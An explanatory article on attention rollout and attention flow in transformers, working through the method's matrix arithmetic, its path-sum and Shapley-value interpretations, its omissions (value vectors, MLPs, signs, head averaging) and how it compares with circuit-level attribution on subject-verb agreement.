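# Attention rollout and how it compares with circuit-level attribution

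## What does it mean to trace a transformer's output back to its input?

Attention rollout is a method for estimating how much each part of a transformer's input contributed to the model's output. A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models and many image classifiers. Its characteristic operation, attention, lets the vector at one position in the input draw on the vectors at other positions, and the network computes a weight for each transfer. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed rollout to combine these weights across layers into one score per input token. Circuit-level attribution is a family of methods for finding the components inside the model, and the connections between them, that produce a given behaviour.

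When a language model continues "the key to the cabinets" with a verb, English grammar requires "is" because the subject, "key", is singular. But the noun next to the verb, "cabinets", is plural and can lead the model to predict "are" instead. Linguists call such a noun an attractor. Language models predict the right verb less often when an attractor stands between subject and verb, and *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) points out that people have trouble with the same constructions. Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on sentences of this kind because grammar gives a clear hypothesis about which input word a competent model has to use to predict the verb.

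### From words to scores

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If every word here is a single token, the sentence has five. The model looks up each token's embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training, in a table. From then on, the model holds one running vector at each token position, and every layer adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies how Pythia-1b, a small open model, handles such sentences. Pythia-1b has 16 layers and a stream of 2,048 numbers at each position.

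Each layer contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. The attention block moves information between positions. Its attention heads, eight per layer in Pythia-1b, run in parallel and add their results to the stream. The MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the width of the stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons, 8,192 per layer in Pythia-1b. Only attention can move the information that "key" is singular to the position where the model predicts the verb. An MLP there can then use that information to make "is" a more likely prediction.

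Before each block, a normalisation step rescales the incoming vector. In the common version, LayerNorm, the model subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that everything except the division is linear up to a constant. Because the divisor depends on the vector, analysts often fix it at its value for the input being studied and treat the rest as matrix arithmetic.

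After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position, here that of "cabinets", by the unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Because the final vector is the sum of the embedding and everything the heads and MLPs have added, each logit also splits into one term per component if the last normalisation is held fixed. Yao and colleagues measure agreement with the agreement gap, the logarithm of the correct verb form's probability divided by the wrong form's. In the fully trained Pythia-1b, the gap averages 3.48 on their test sentences, so the correct form is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. The remaining errors occur on sentences with an attractor of the opposite number.

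### Where a head looks and what it moves

Write $x_j$ for the residual-stream vector at position $j$ as it enters a layer, after normalisation. What one attention head adds to the stream at position $i$ is then

$$\text{head}(i)=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right).$$

The four matrices are learned. $W_Q$ turns the vector at position $i$ into a query, $W_K$ turns the vector at position $j$ into a key (unrelated to the noun in the example), $W_V$ produces a value, and $W_O$ maps the value back into the stream. The constant $d_h$ is the width of the head's internal vectors. The condition $j\le i$ holds in models that generate text from left to right, where a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Encoders such as BERT, an early language model that processes a whole text at once, drop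 this condition.

The formula separates into two computations. The QK computation uses queries and keys to produce the attention weights $a_{ij}$, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 over all $j$. These weights determine which positions the head reads from. The OV transformation, $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$, determines what the head writes based on what it reads. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the independence of the two with a thought experiment in which a model is run once to record all its attention weights, then run again with those attention weights frozen. If the model has only attention layers and normalisation is ignored, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because the only nonlinearity is in computing the attention weights.

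An attention map, the usual way to visualize a head, shows only the attention weights $a_{ij}$. Suppose a head at the final position gives weight 0.5 to the opening "the" and 0.3 to "key". If the OV transformation maps the vector at "the" almost to zero and extracts grammatical number from the vector at "key", then "key" supplies nearly all of the head's output despite its smaller weight.

In a trained model, too, an attention map may not show what a head's output contains. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, looked for the parts of Gemma 2B, a Google model, that determine whether it produces a singular or plural verb. The head with the largest effect was in layer 13. Its output at the final position varied mainly along a single direction, which separated singular from plural subjects. A neuron in the same layer's MLP responded to that direction,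 with positive activations favouring forms such as "are" and negative ones favouring "is" and "has". Yet the head attended broadly over the context instead of picking out the subject noun, so its attention map alone would give little reason to suspect that it transmits the subject's number.

### How words mix on the way up

A head that attends to all positions can still pick up the grammatical number of one particular noun, probably partly because that information has spread to several positions by the middle layers. In Ferrando and Costa-jussà's sentences, a relative clause followed the subject, and the positions of "that" and the verb after it had already received information from the subject by then.

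A small calculation shows what this does to an attention map. Leave out MLPs and normalisation, and suppose that in layer 1 the position of "to" attends to "key" with weight 0.8. Its vector now contains $x_{\text{to}} + 0.8\,x_{\text{key}}W_{OV}^{1}$, plus smaller terms. In layer 2 the final position attends to "to" with weight 0.9 and so receives

$$0.9\,x_{\text{to}}W_{OV}^{2} + 0.72\,x_{\text{key}}W_{OV}^{1}W_{OV}^{2}.$$

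The layer-2 map puts a weight of 0.9 on "to", a preposition that has no grammatical number. The information that "key" is singular arrives through the other term, which the map does not show. This kind of detour is realistic, since Yao and colleagues found neurons at the preposition's position that carry part of the agreement signal in Pythia-1b.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much the 12-layer version of BERT mixes information across positions. They ran 408 examples (21,723 tokens) through the model and computed how sensitive each position's vector was to a small change in each input embedding. They defined a token's contribution as the size of that sensitivity, as a share of the total over all input tokens. The median contribution of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the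 last. In the last two layers, some other token was the largest contributor at 30% of positions.

These shares measure sensitivity to small changes, which indicates mixing but is not a literal proportion of content. The examples averaged 58 tokens, so an even split would give each token less than 2%, and 10.7% is well above that. A learned linear map followed by a nearest-neighbour search also identified the right input token for 93% of last-layer vectors. Still, a vector can be recognisable as the one at "cabinets" while much of its content comes from other tokens. Attention in a high layer connects these mixtures, so a last-layer map that labels its rows and columns with the input words misdescribes them.

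### Which words mattered, and which parts did the work

Attribution means dividing responsibility for an output among inputs or internal parts. The first step is to choose which output to explain. The logit of "is" reflects many things, including whether a verb fits in that position at all. Ferrando and colleagues describe contrastive methods that avoid this problem by explaining the difference between two candidate tokens. For subject-verb agreement, the natural target is the difference between "is" and "are".

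Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, distinguishes asking which inputs matter from asking which components compute the output. An answer to the first question is a list of scores, one for each of the five tokens, which is what attention rollout produces. An answer to the second names heads, MLPs or single neurons, and a circuit also includes the connections between them. We can know that "key" decided the verb without knowing which components carried its grammatical number, or know that a head transmits number without knowing which noun it came from, since the head may do this for whatever noun the earlier layers have marked as the subject.

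The most direct way to test either kind of answer is ablation, which means removing a token or a component's contribution, running the model again, and measuring the change. In the Bau Lab notes' procedure for tokens, the experimenter records the probability $p$ of the output on the full input, removes or masks token $i$, records the new probability $p_i$, and gives the token the score $p-p_i$. This takes one extra run per token. For a component, the experimenter overwrites its output during the run with either zeros (zero ablation) or its average over many inputs (mean ablation). When Yao and colleagues replaced the output of a single head in layer 13 of Pythia-1b with its average, the agreement gap fell from 3.48 to 1.15. Changing the subject in the input from singular to plural, as from "key" to "keys", reversed the gap to −3.48.

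Ablation has its own weaknesses. Deleting a word can leave ungrammatical text such as "The to the cabinets", and a model's response to it may be a poor guide to how the model handles normal sentences. Setting activations to zero can likewise push later layers into states that never occur in ordinary use, which is why averages are preferable. Ablation can also miss redundant heads. As Kadem and Zheng (2026) explain in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, if two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, and both look unimportant until someone removes them together.

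Ablation can check attention maps without relying on intuition. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural, which it did with 96% accuracy. The model predicts from a special summary token, so they compared that token's attention to each position with the effect of replacing the word there with an "unknown" marker. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.69 in layer 1 and between −0.11 and 0.29 in layers 2 to 6. The mixing of information across positions would produce such a drop, because each position holds only its own word in layer 1 but not in later layers. But the weights in the three sentences they plotted were also almost uniform above layer 3, and nearly uniform weights cannot rank words well whether or not the vectors are mixed. The experiment does not separate these two causes.

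### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can be plausible without being at all faithful. Early in training, after 512 steps, the Pythia models that Yao and colleagues followed preferred the singular verb whatever the subject was, so they completed "the key to the cabinets" correctly with "is". A heat map highlighting "key" would seem to explain this success, but it would be unfaithful, because the models would also have answered "is" for "keys".

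Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness because people who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matches the model would not need the explanation. They also rule out testing faithfulness by whether explanations help people in their work. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats that property separately and calls it utility. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would learn to distrust the cases with highlighted punctuation, even though every highlight is false.

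Attention maps gained much of their early credibility because they looked plausible. Kadem and Zheng recount how researchers found heads that link verbs to their objects and pronouns to the nouns they refer to. In later experiments, researchers constructed very different attention weights that left the predictions unchanged, and found that removing heavily attended words often had little effect.

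Explanations can be tested by intervention. If a set of token scores is faithful, erasing the high-scoring tokens should change the output and erasing the low-scoring ones should not. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this test assumes each token contributes independently of the others, which they do not endorse. Subject-verb agreement gives some reason to doubt it, since how much "cabinets" interferes with the choice of verb may well depend on how clearly the model has identified "key" as the subject, and a single score per token cannot represent that dependence. They also expect every method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation simpler than the model must lose information somewhere. They therefore recommend measuring how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs, rather than asking whether it is faithful without qualification.

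## How does attention rollout compute a score for each input token?

In the two-layer calculation for "the key to the cabinets", the route from "key" through "to" to the final position has weight 0.72, the product of the two attention weights along it. Attention rollout multiplies the weights along every route through the network in this way and adds up the products for each input token. Abnar and Zuidema base the method on the single assumption that the identities of the input tokens combine linearly from layer to layer in the proportions given by the attention weights. Under this assumption, the scores can be computed from the attention weights of a single forward pass using only matrix arithmetic.

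### The four steps

For a given input, a layer with $H$ heads produces $H$ matrices of attention weights $a_{ij}$. Rollout first averages these matrices to get one matrix $W_l$ for layer $l$. (Unlike $W_V$, $W_l$ is not a learned matrix.) The entries of $W_l$ are non-negative and each row sums to 1, so it is row-stochastic.

The second step accounts for the residual stream. If $V_l$ stacks the vectors of all positions, Abnar and Zuidema write an attention layer as

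$$V_{l+1}=V_l+W_lV_l=(W_l+I)V_l,$$

where the identity matrix $I$ stands for the unchanged copy. The rows of $W_l+I$ sum to 2, so they halve it:

$$A_l=0.5\,W_l+0.5\,I.$$

Each position now takes half of its content from itself and half from the positions it attends to. The equation omits the OV transformation, and the even split is a convention rather than a value measured in the model.

Third, rollout multiplies the matrices in the order of the layers, with the first layer on the right:

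$$R=A_L\,A_{L-1}\cdots A_1.$$

The last step is to read off the row of $R$ for the position from which the model makes its prediction. In Abnar and Zuidema's classifier this is the special summary token, and in a model that predicts the next word it is the final position. Some models don't predict from a single position. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) describes a model that predicts a person's age from metabolic measurements, with one token per measurement. This model averages the vectors at all positions before the prediction, so Biccari, Huang and Zuazua sum each column of $R$, which ranks the tokens exactly as an average of the rows would.

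None of the four steps depends on which output is being explained, so rollout gives each input token the same score for "is" as for "are". Researchers therefore call rollout class-agnostic. The rollout function in PyHealth, a software library for medical prediction models, accepts a target class argument for compatibility with other methods but ignores it.

### A three-token example

Take a model with two layers and three tokens, and suppose that it predicts from position 3. The head-averaged attention matrix of layer 1, and the matrix that rollout makes from it, are

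$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.1&0.1\\0.2&0.6&0.2\\0.6&0.2&0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.05&0.05\\0.1&0.8&0.1\\0.3&0.1&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

Only row 3 matters in layer 2. It is $(0.2,\,0.6,\,0.2)$ in $W_2$ and becomes $(0.1,\,0.3,\,0.6)$ in $A_2$. Multiplying this row by $A_1$ gives the rollout scores $(0.30,\ 0.305,\ 0.395)$.

An attention map of the last layer would show token 2 with three times the weight of token 1. Rollout puts them almost level. The reason becomes visible when we write out the routes from position 3 at the top to each input token, sorted by the position they pass through between the two layers:

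| Position in between | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| Sum | 0.30 | 0.305 | 0.395 |

More than half of token 1's score comes through position 3 itself. Position 3 attended strongly to token 1 in layer 1, and the residual stream carried the result to later layers.

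### Why the product is a sum over paths

The table is matrix multiplication written out in full. For $L$ layers, the entry for output position $i$ and input token $j$ is

$$R_{ij}=\sum_{k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}}(A_L)_{i\,k_{L-1}}\,(A_{L-1})_{k_{L-1}k_{L-2}}\cdots(A_1)_{k_1 j}.$$

Each choice of intermediate positions $k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}$ defines one path through the network. A path's weight is the product of its edge weights, and the sum runs over all $n^{L-1}$ paths, where $n$ is the number of tokens. With 12 layers and ten tokens, there are 100 billion paths to each token, and the matrix product sums their weights without listing the paths. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) proves the same identity for left-to-right models, whose matrices have zeros above the diagonal. From the last layer to the first, a path in these models can only stay at the same position or move to an earlier one.

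Every row of $R$ sums to 1, whatever the number of layers. Each $A_l$ is row-stochastic, so $A_l\mathbf 1=\mathbf 1$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, and therefore $R\mathbf 1=A_L\cdots A_1\mathbf 1=\mathbf 1$. Because the total is fixed, one token's score can rise only if another's falls. The scores also cannot be negative, so rollout cannot represent a token such as "cabinets" that pushes the model away from the right answer.

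*An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026) treats $R$ as the transition matrix of a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current position. A walker starts at the output position above the top layer and descends one layer at a time. At each layer, the walker stays at the same position with probability 1/2 and otherwise jumps to another with probabilities equal to the attention weights. A token's rollout score is the probability that the walk ends at that token.

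The coin comes from the residual term. Multiplying out the two-layer product makes its part in the scores explicit:

$$R=\tfrac14\left(I+W_1+W_2+W_2W_1\right).$$

In the example, row 3 of the four terms is $(0,0,1)$, $(0.6,0.2,0.2)$, $(0.2,0.6,0.2)$ and $(0.40,0.42,0.18)$. The identity matrix contributes 0.25 of token 3's score of 0.395, whatever the attention weights are. This fixed part halves with each added layer, so in a 12-layer model it is only 1/4,096, and the typical path uses attention in about half of the layers. Abnar and Zuidema also observed that the residual connections fade from their rollout maps in the higher layers.

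Rola also writes the general form $(1-\alpha)I+\alpha W_l$, in which $\alpha=\tfrac12$ gives rollout and $\alpha=1$ drops the residual stream. The choice of $\alpha$ can change the ranking. In the example, $\alpha=1$ keeps only the last term, so the scores become $(0.40,0.42,0.18)$ and token 3 falls from first to last.

*Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) multiplies the matrices $I+W_l$ without halving them. Each row of the product then sums to $2^L$ instead of 1, but the factor is the same for every token, so the order of the scores doesn't change.

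Abnar and Zuidema developed the method for encoders, and they warn about using it on models that generate text. In those models, early tokens are visible from more positions, so more paths lead to them. For example, if three tokens in a two-layer model of this kind attend evenly to every position they can see, rollout for position 3 is about $(0.32,\,0.24,\,0.44)$. Token 1 scores higher than token 2, although every position that can see both attends to them equally. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can see before applying the method.

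### Attention flow

The same paper proposes a second way of combining the weights, called attention flow. It treats each edge of the attention graph as a pipe whose capacity is the edge's entry in $A_l$. No pipe may carry more than its capacity, and at every node between the source and the destination, the amount leaving must equal the amount arriving. The score of an input token is the maximum flow, the largest amount that can pass from the output position to that token.

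Attention flow weights a single path by the smallest capacity among its edges, whereas rollout multiplies the weights of all its edges. Adding up these smallest capacities across paths does not in general give the total flow, because two paths may share an edge. If both run through an edge of capacity 0.2, they can carry only 0.2 between them, not 0.4. A maximum-flow algorithm has to find the best way to share such edges.

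With two layers and one output position, no two paths to the same token share an edge, so for the three-token example we can simply add:

- token 1: min(0.1, 0.9) + min(0.3, 0.1) + min(0.6, 0.3) = 0.50
- token 2: min(0.1, 0.05) + min(0.3, 0.8) + min(0.6, 0.1) = 0.45
- token 3: min(0.1, 0.05) + min(0.3, 0.1) + min(0.6, 0.6) = 0.75

Tokens 1 and 2 swap ranks under attention flow. Token 1's main route, with edges of 0.6 and 0.3, counts for 0.18 in rollout and 0.30 in attention flow. Token 2's main route, with edges of 0.3 and 0.8, rises only from 0.24 to 0.30. Taking the minimum does not penalise a route for having several middling edges, and token 1 depends more on such a route. The three attention flow scores add up to 1.70, so they are not shares of a total, because each maximum flow is calculated separately using the network's full capacity.

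Abnar and Zuidema describe rollout as stricter than attention flow because rollout passes content on in exact proportion to the attention weights, while flow measures the most that could get through. Flow scores tend to spread over a group of well-attended tokens, while rollout scores tend to concentrate on fewer. Abnar and Zuidema found flow somewhat more reliable in their tests. However, neither definition follows from what a transformer computes, and the example shows that the two methods can give different answers about which of two tokens matters more, even with the same weights.

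### What the two methods cost

For a model with $d$ layers and an input of $n$ tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give the computational complexity of rollout as $O(dn^2)$ and that of attention flow as $O(d^2n^4)$. These expressions describe how the number of arithmetic steps grows, ignoring constant factors and excluding the steps needed to run the model itself. The head-averaged attention graph has $dn^2$ edges, and carrying one row down through all the layers takes $dn^2$ multiplications, so the figure for rollout fits the scores for a single output position. Computing the whole matrix $R$ with standard matrix multiplication takes on the order of $dn^3$ steps.

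The time complexity given for attention flow is the square of the number of edges. One way to get this is to run a maximum-flow algorithm once for each of the $n$ input tokens, with each run taking time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of edges, $dn\times dn^2$. For 12 layers and 512 tokens, $dn^2$ is about 3 million and its square is about 10 trillion.

In practice, the difference in running time is much smaller on short inputs. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, timed both methods on a ten-word sentence. Rollout took 0.154 seconds and their version of attention flow took 2.301 seconds. They also list newer algorithms whose running time grows almost in proportion to the number of edges, so $d^2n^4$ is no longer the best bound. They still name running time on long inputs as their main limitation. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in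 *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, suggest shrinking the network when it becomes too large, for example by merging layers or treating the pieces of one word as a single node.

### Are attention flows Shapley values?

Attention flow also attracted interest for a theoretical reason. The Shapley value comes from game theory and answers the question of how to divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. A payoff function $v$ gives the amount $v(S)$ that each group $S$ of players would earn by itself. Let the $n$ players join one after another, and note by how much the payoff rises when player $i$ joins. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of that rise over all possible orders:

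$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\bigl[v(\text{players before }i\text{, and }i)-v(\text{players before }i)\bigr].$$

The Shapley value is the only way to divide the full payoff among the players that satisfies three conditions. A player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, two players who always change it by the same amount get equal shares, and a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's shares in each. If token scores were Shapley values, they would satisfy these conditions too.

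Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, offer a proof that attention flows are Shapley values and that raw attention weights are not. For raw weights, they argue by contradiction. Shapley values must add up to the whole payoff, so the payoff must be the sum of the attention weights, and a player's value must be the total attention it receives. But if a player attends to others, its outgoing weights sum to exactly 1. Adding it therefore raises the payoff by 1 in every order, so its Shapley value is 1 however much attention it receives. This is a contradiction when some players receive more attention than others. They say that a trivial extension of this argument shows that rollout values are not Shapley values either.

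Their proof that attention flow gives Shapley values treats the tokens of a single layer as the players and the total flow through them as the payoff. They compute one maximum flow for the whole graph. Blocking a token removes the flow through it and, they argue, leaves the flow through the others unchanged, because tokens in the same layer aren't connected to each other. Each token therefore adds a fixed amount to the payoff, regardless of the order in which tokens are added, and that amount is its Shapley value.

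Metzger and colleagues object that tokens in one layer can still depend on the same limited capacity further along. In their example, a node attends to two tokens with weight 0.5 each and receives attention of only 0.5 from the layer above. Flow from either token alone could fill the whole 0.5, so the amount the second token adds depends on whether the first is already included. A maximum flow may send everything through one token and nothing through the other, although the two are interchangeable. The original construction may therefore violate the condition of equal shares. Metzger and colleagues are cautious about this because Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had not formally defined their network.

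Azarkhalili and Libbrecht call the 2021 definition "not well-defined" because Shapley values are unique, whereas a network often has many different maximum flows with the same total. In the three-token example, a joint flow from position 3 to all three input tokens has a maximum of 1, and it can reach that total with either 0.5 or nothing going to token 1. In their experiments, two equivalent ways of setting up the same network gave different token scores for every sentence they tried. This ambiguity in how a single joint flow divides among the tokens doesn't affect the scores $(0.50,0.45,0.75)$, because Abnar and Zuidema compute a separate maximum flow for each token, and the size of a maximum flow is always unique.

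Both groups propose a fix. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a logarithmic penalty that keeps the flow on each edge away from zero and from full capacity, which leaves only one solution. Metzger and colleagues return to computing a separate maximum flow for each token and define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. Each token then always adds its own flow to the payoff, so that flow is its Shapley value. They call this correspondence trivial, and it is, because the construction works for any list of numbers. For example, rollout scores are also Shapley values if we define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' rollout scores. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proof that no game could yield attention weights rules this out only because they count the attention that a group's members give, not the attention they receive.

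So the Shapley label gives little reason to prefer attention flow. In all three versions, the payoff is an amount of flow in the attention graph, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that it does not reflect whether the prediction is correct. The Shapley guarantees only ensure that this flow is divided fairly. A token with no flow has a Shapley value of zero, but deleting it could still change the prediction.

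### Common variants

Much of the software that draws rollout maps departs from the published method, mostly in how it combines the heads. *Explainability for Vision Transformers (in PyTorch)*, a code repository for image models, offers the minimum or the maximum over the heads in place of the average, and an option to set the smallest weights in each layer to zero. The documentation of *Explainability for Vision Transformers (in PyTorch)* reports that the minimum, or the maximum together with this filter, seems to work better than the average. It supports the remark with sample images and no measurements. (The repository also has a version that weights attention by gradients to make the maps class-specific.)

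Suppose one head distributes its attention over three tokens as $(0.8,0.1,0.1)$ and another as $(0.1,0.1,0.8)$. The average is $(0.45,0.1,0.45)$, the maximum $(0.8,0.1,0.8)$ and the minimum $(0.1,0.1,0.1)$. The maximum gives a token a high weight if any head does. The minimum does so only if every head does, so here all three tokens get the same low weight. Only the average still sums to 1. After adding the identity matrix, the software has to rescale the rows, which makes the residual stream's share depend on how the heads were combined. That share is one half with the average, 37% with the maximum (1 out of 2.7) and 77% with the minimum (1 out of 1.3).

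Besides removing noise, dropping small weights can create a contrast between tokens that is absent from the full sum over paths. If we remove every weight below 0.5 from the three-token example and rescale the rows, the scores change from $(0.30,0.305,0.395)$ to about $(0.23,0.38,0.39)$. Tokens 1 and 2 were nearly tied, but token 2 now scores clearly higher because many of token 1's paths ran through small weights.

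Hugging Face hosts a viewer based on this repository that drops the lowest 90% of weights by default. It picks them from the layer's whole matrix, so a position that spreads its attention evenly can lose all of its weights and keep only its own content. When rescaling, the viewer's code also mistakenly divides each entry by the sum of the row whose number matches the entry's column, instead of the sum of the entry's own row. This has no effect when heads are averaged and no weights are dropped, because every row then sums to 1. Under the default setting, the rows may not sum to 1, and the result is no longer strictly a rollout. PyHealth supports only averaging across heads.

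Researchers sometimes want a map for one head instead of a whole layer. It would be tempting to multiply the matrices of head 3 in every layer, but the number of a head means nothing across layers. We could renumber the heads of any layer, along with their learned matrices, and the model would compute exactly the same function. Each head also reads a stream to which all the heads below it have contributed. Abnar and Zuidema therefore use the individual head only in the layer of interest and the ordinary head-averaged rollout for everything beneath:

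$$R_{l,h}=A_{l,h}\,A_{l-1}\cdots A_1.$$

Metzger and colleagues follow a single head number through all layers in some of their flow networks. They acknowledge the problem, but report that heads tend to keep their tasks from layer to layer and that the maps were useful. Their evidence is a handful of cases. In one, a model translated "The pilot lost her suitcase" into German with a male pilot, and the map for one head number included "her" while the map for another did not.

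## What does attention rollout leave out, and when does that mislead?

Rollout would describe a transformer exactly if each layer only replaced half of every position's vector with an average of the vectors that position attends to, but real layers do more. Several of rollout's omissions distort the scores even in a one-layer model, while others distort them only when we multiply the matrices of many layers.

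### Inside a single layer

The OV transformation can make a heavily weighted token contribute little to a head's output. If a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, and another a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5, the first adds 0.09 to the output and the second adds 0.5, more than five times as much. Rollout instead gives the first token nine times the weight of the second. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (Chen and Nordling, 2026) describes standard rollout as equivalent to assuming that the value projection is the identity matrix.

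*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines one such head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a Google model. The head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker that opens the text. Of the value vectors the paper plots, the apostrophe's is the longest and the marker's is the shortest. The head's output is therefore smallest when it attends to the marker, however high the attention weight is.

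With more than one layer, the direction of a head's output matters as well as its length. In the earlier calculation, the information about "key" reached the final position through the product $W_{OV}^1W_{OV}^2$. If the layer-1 head writes only into directions that the layer-2 head maps to zero, none of that information reaches the final position by this route, even though the attention weights along it still multiply to 0.72.

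Rollout also leaves out the sign of each token's contribution, because attention weights are never negative. Suppose the final position gives a weight of 0.4 to both "key" and "cabinets". If each unit of weight on "key" raises the logit of "is" relative to "are" by 5, and each unit on "cabinets" lowers it by 4, the contributions are +2.0 and −1.6, but rollout gives the two tokens equal credit. Abnar and Zuidema plotted two sentences that show this ambiguity. In one that the model classified correctly, rollout scored both the subject, "article", and the attractor, "systems", fairly high. In one that the model got wrong, rollout gave a high score to a plural noun that was not the subject, and they suggest that this can explain the error. But a noun other than the subject scored high in both sentences, so a high score alone doesn't show whether that noun misled the model.

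A token's importance also depends on which output is being explained. One token might raise the logit of "is" by 2 and leave the logit of "are" unchanged, while another raises both by 3 because it signals that a verb comes next. The second token matters more for the logit of "is", but only the first matters for the choice between "is" and "are". Rollout is class-agnostic, meaning its scores don't depend on the output being explained, so they can match at most one of these rankings.

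Rollout has no term for the MLP blocks. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (Liang, Zhong et al., 2025) gives the usual justification that an MLP gathers nothing from other tokens. That is true, but an MLP can still change how much of the gathered content survives. Suppose attention brings a signal of 0.5 from each of two tokens to one position, where a neuron outputs $\max(0, s-0.8)$ for a total signal $s$. The neuron outputs 0.2, and deleting either token reduces that to 0. If the threshold were 1.2 and the attention weights stayed the same, the neuron would output 0 with or without the tokens.

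Rollout also always assumes an even split between the residual stream and attention. Suppose a position's stream vector has length 9 and the attention block adds a vector of length 1 in the same direction, so that attention supplies a tenth of the result. If attention supplied the same share in all 12 layers of a model, about 28% of the final vector ($0.9^{12}$) would have come through the residual stream without passing through any head. Rollout puts that share at 0.02% ($0.5^{12}$).

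No single corrected split would fit every position either, partly because of normalisation. Each block rescales the stream before using it, so an addition of length 5 makes up a third of the result where the stream has length 10, but about 5% where it has length 100. Differences of this size occur. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* that the first token's vector in Meta's Llama-2-7B suddenly becomes much longer around layer 2.

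Averaging over heads hides which head did the work. If one head in eight gives "key" a weight of 0.96 and the others give it almost nothing, the average is 0.12, even if the other seven write next to nothing. The average also enters the product across layers. For two layers of $H$ heads each, with $W_l^{(h)}$ for the attention matrix of head $h$ in layer $l$,

$$W_2W_1=\frac{1}{H^2}\sum_{g=1}^{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}W_2^{(g)}W_1^{(h)},$$

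so rollout links every head in layer 1 to every head in layer 2 with equal strength. With eight heads there are 64 such pairs, and in the trained model perhaps only a few of them pass anything on. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) describes a partial remedy for models that handle video and text. It replaces the plain average with a weighted one, in which heads with stronger peak attention to the image tokens count for more. The weighting still relies on attention alone, so a head that attends strongly and writes little would count for too much.

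Finally, rollout takes the attention weights as given. A token can influence the output by changing where a head attends, even if it supplies no content itself. For example, a head might give "key" a weight of 0.9, but only 0.3 if an earlier layer had not used "the" to mark "key" as a noun. In that case, "the" is responsible for two thirds of what the head moves from "key". This influence runs through the QK computation, and no path in the attention graph represents it.

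### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were already arguing about whether attention weights explain anything before Abnar and Zuidema proposed rollout. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that faithful weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions. They mainly used BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. None of their models were transformers.

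For the first property, they used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to compare the attention weights with gradients and with the change in output after deleting each word. In the recurrent network, the average correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. In simpler models that encode each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. The recurrent network blends neighbouring words into each vector before applying attention, and this comparison suggests that the blending accounts for much of the disagreement between attention and gradients.

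To test the second property, Jain and Wallace searched each text for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original but left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste". With alternative weights that favoured "was", it made the same prediction, 0.01 on a scale where 0 is negative. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction. Abnar and Zuidema cite Serrano and Smith, also from 2019, for the related finding that attention weights need not match the relative importance of the input tokens.

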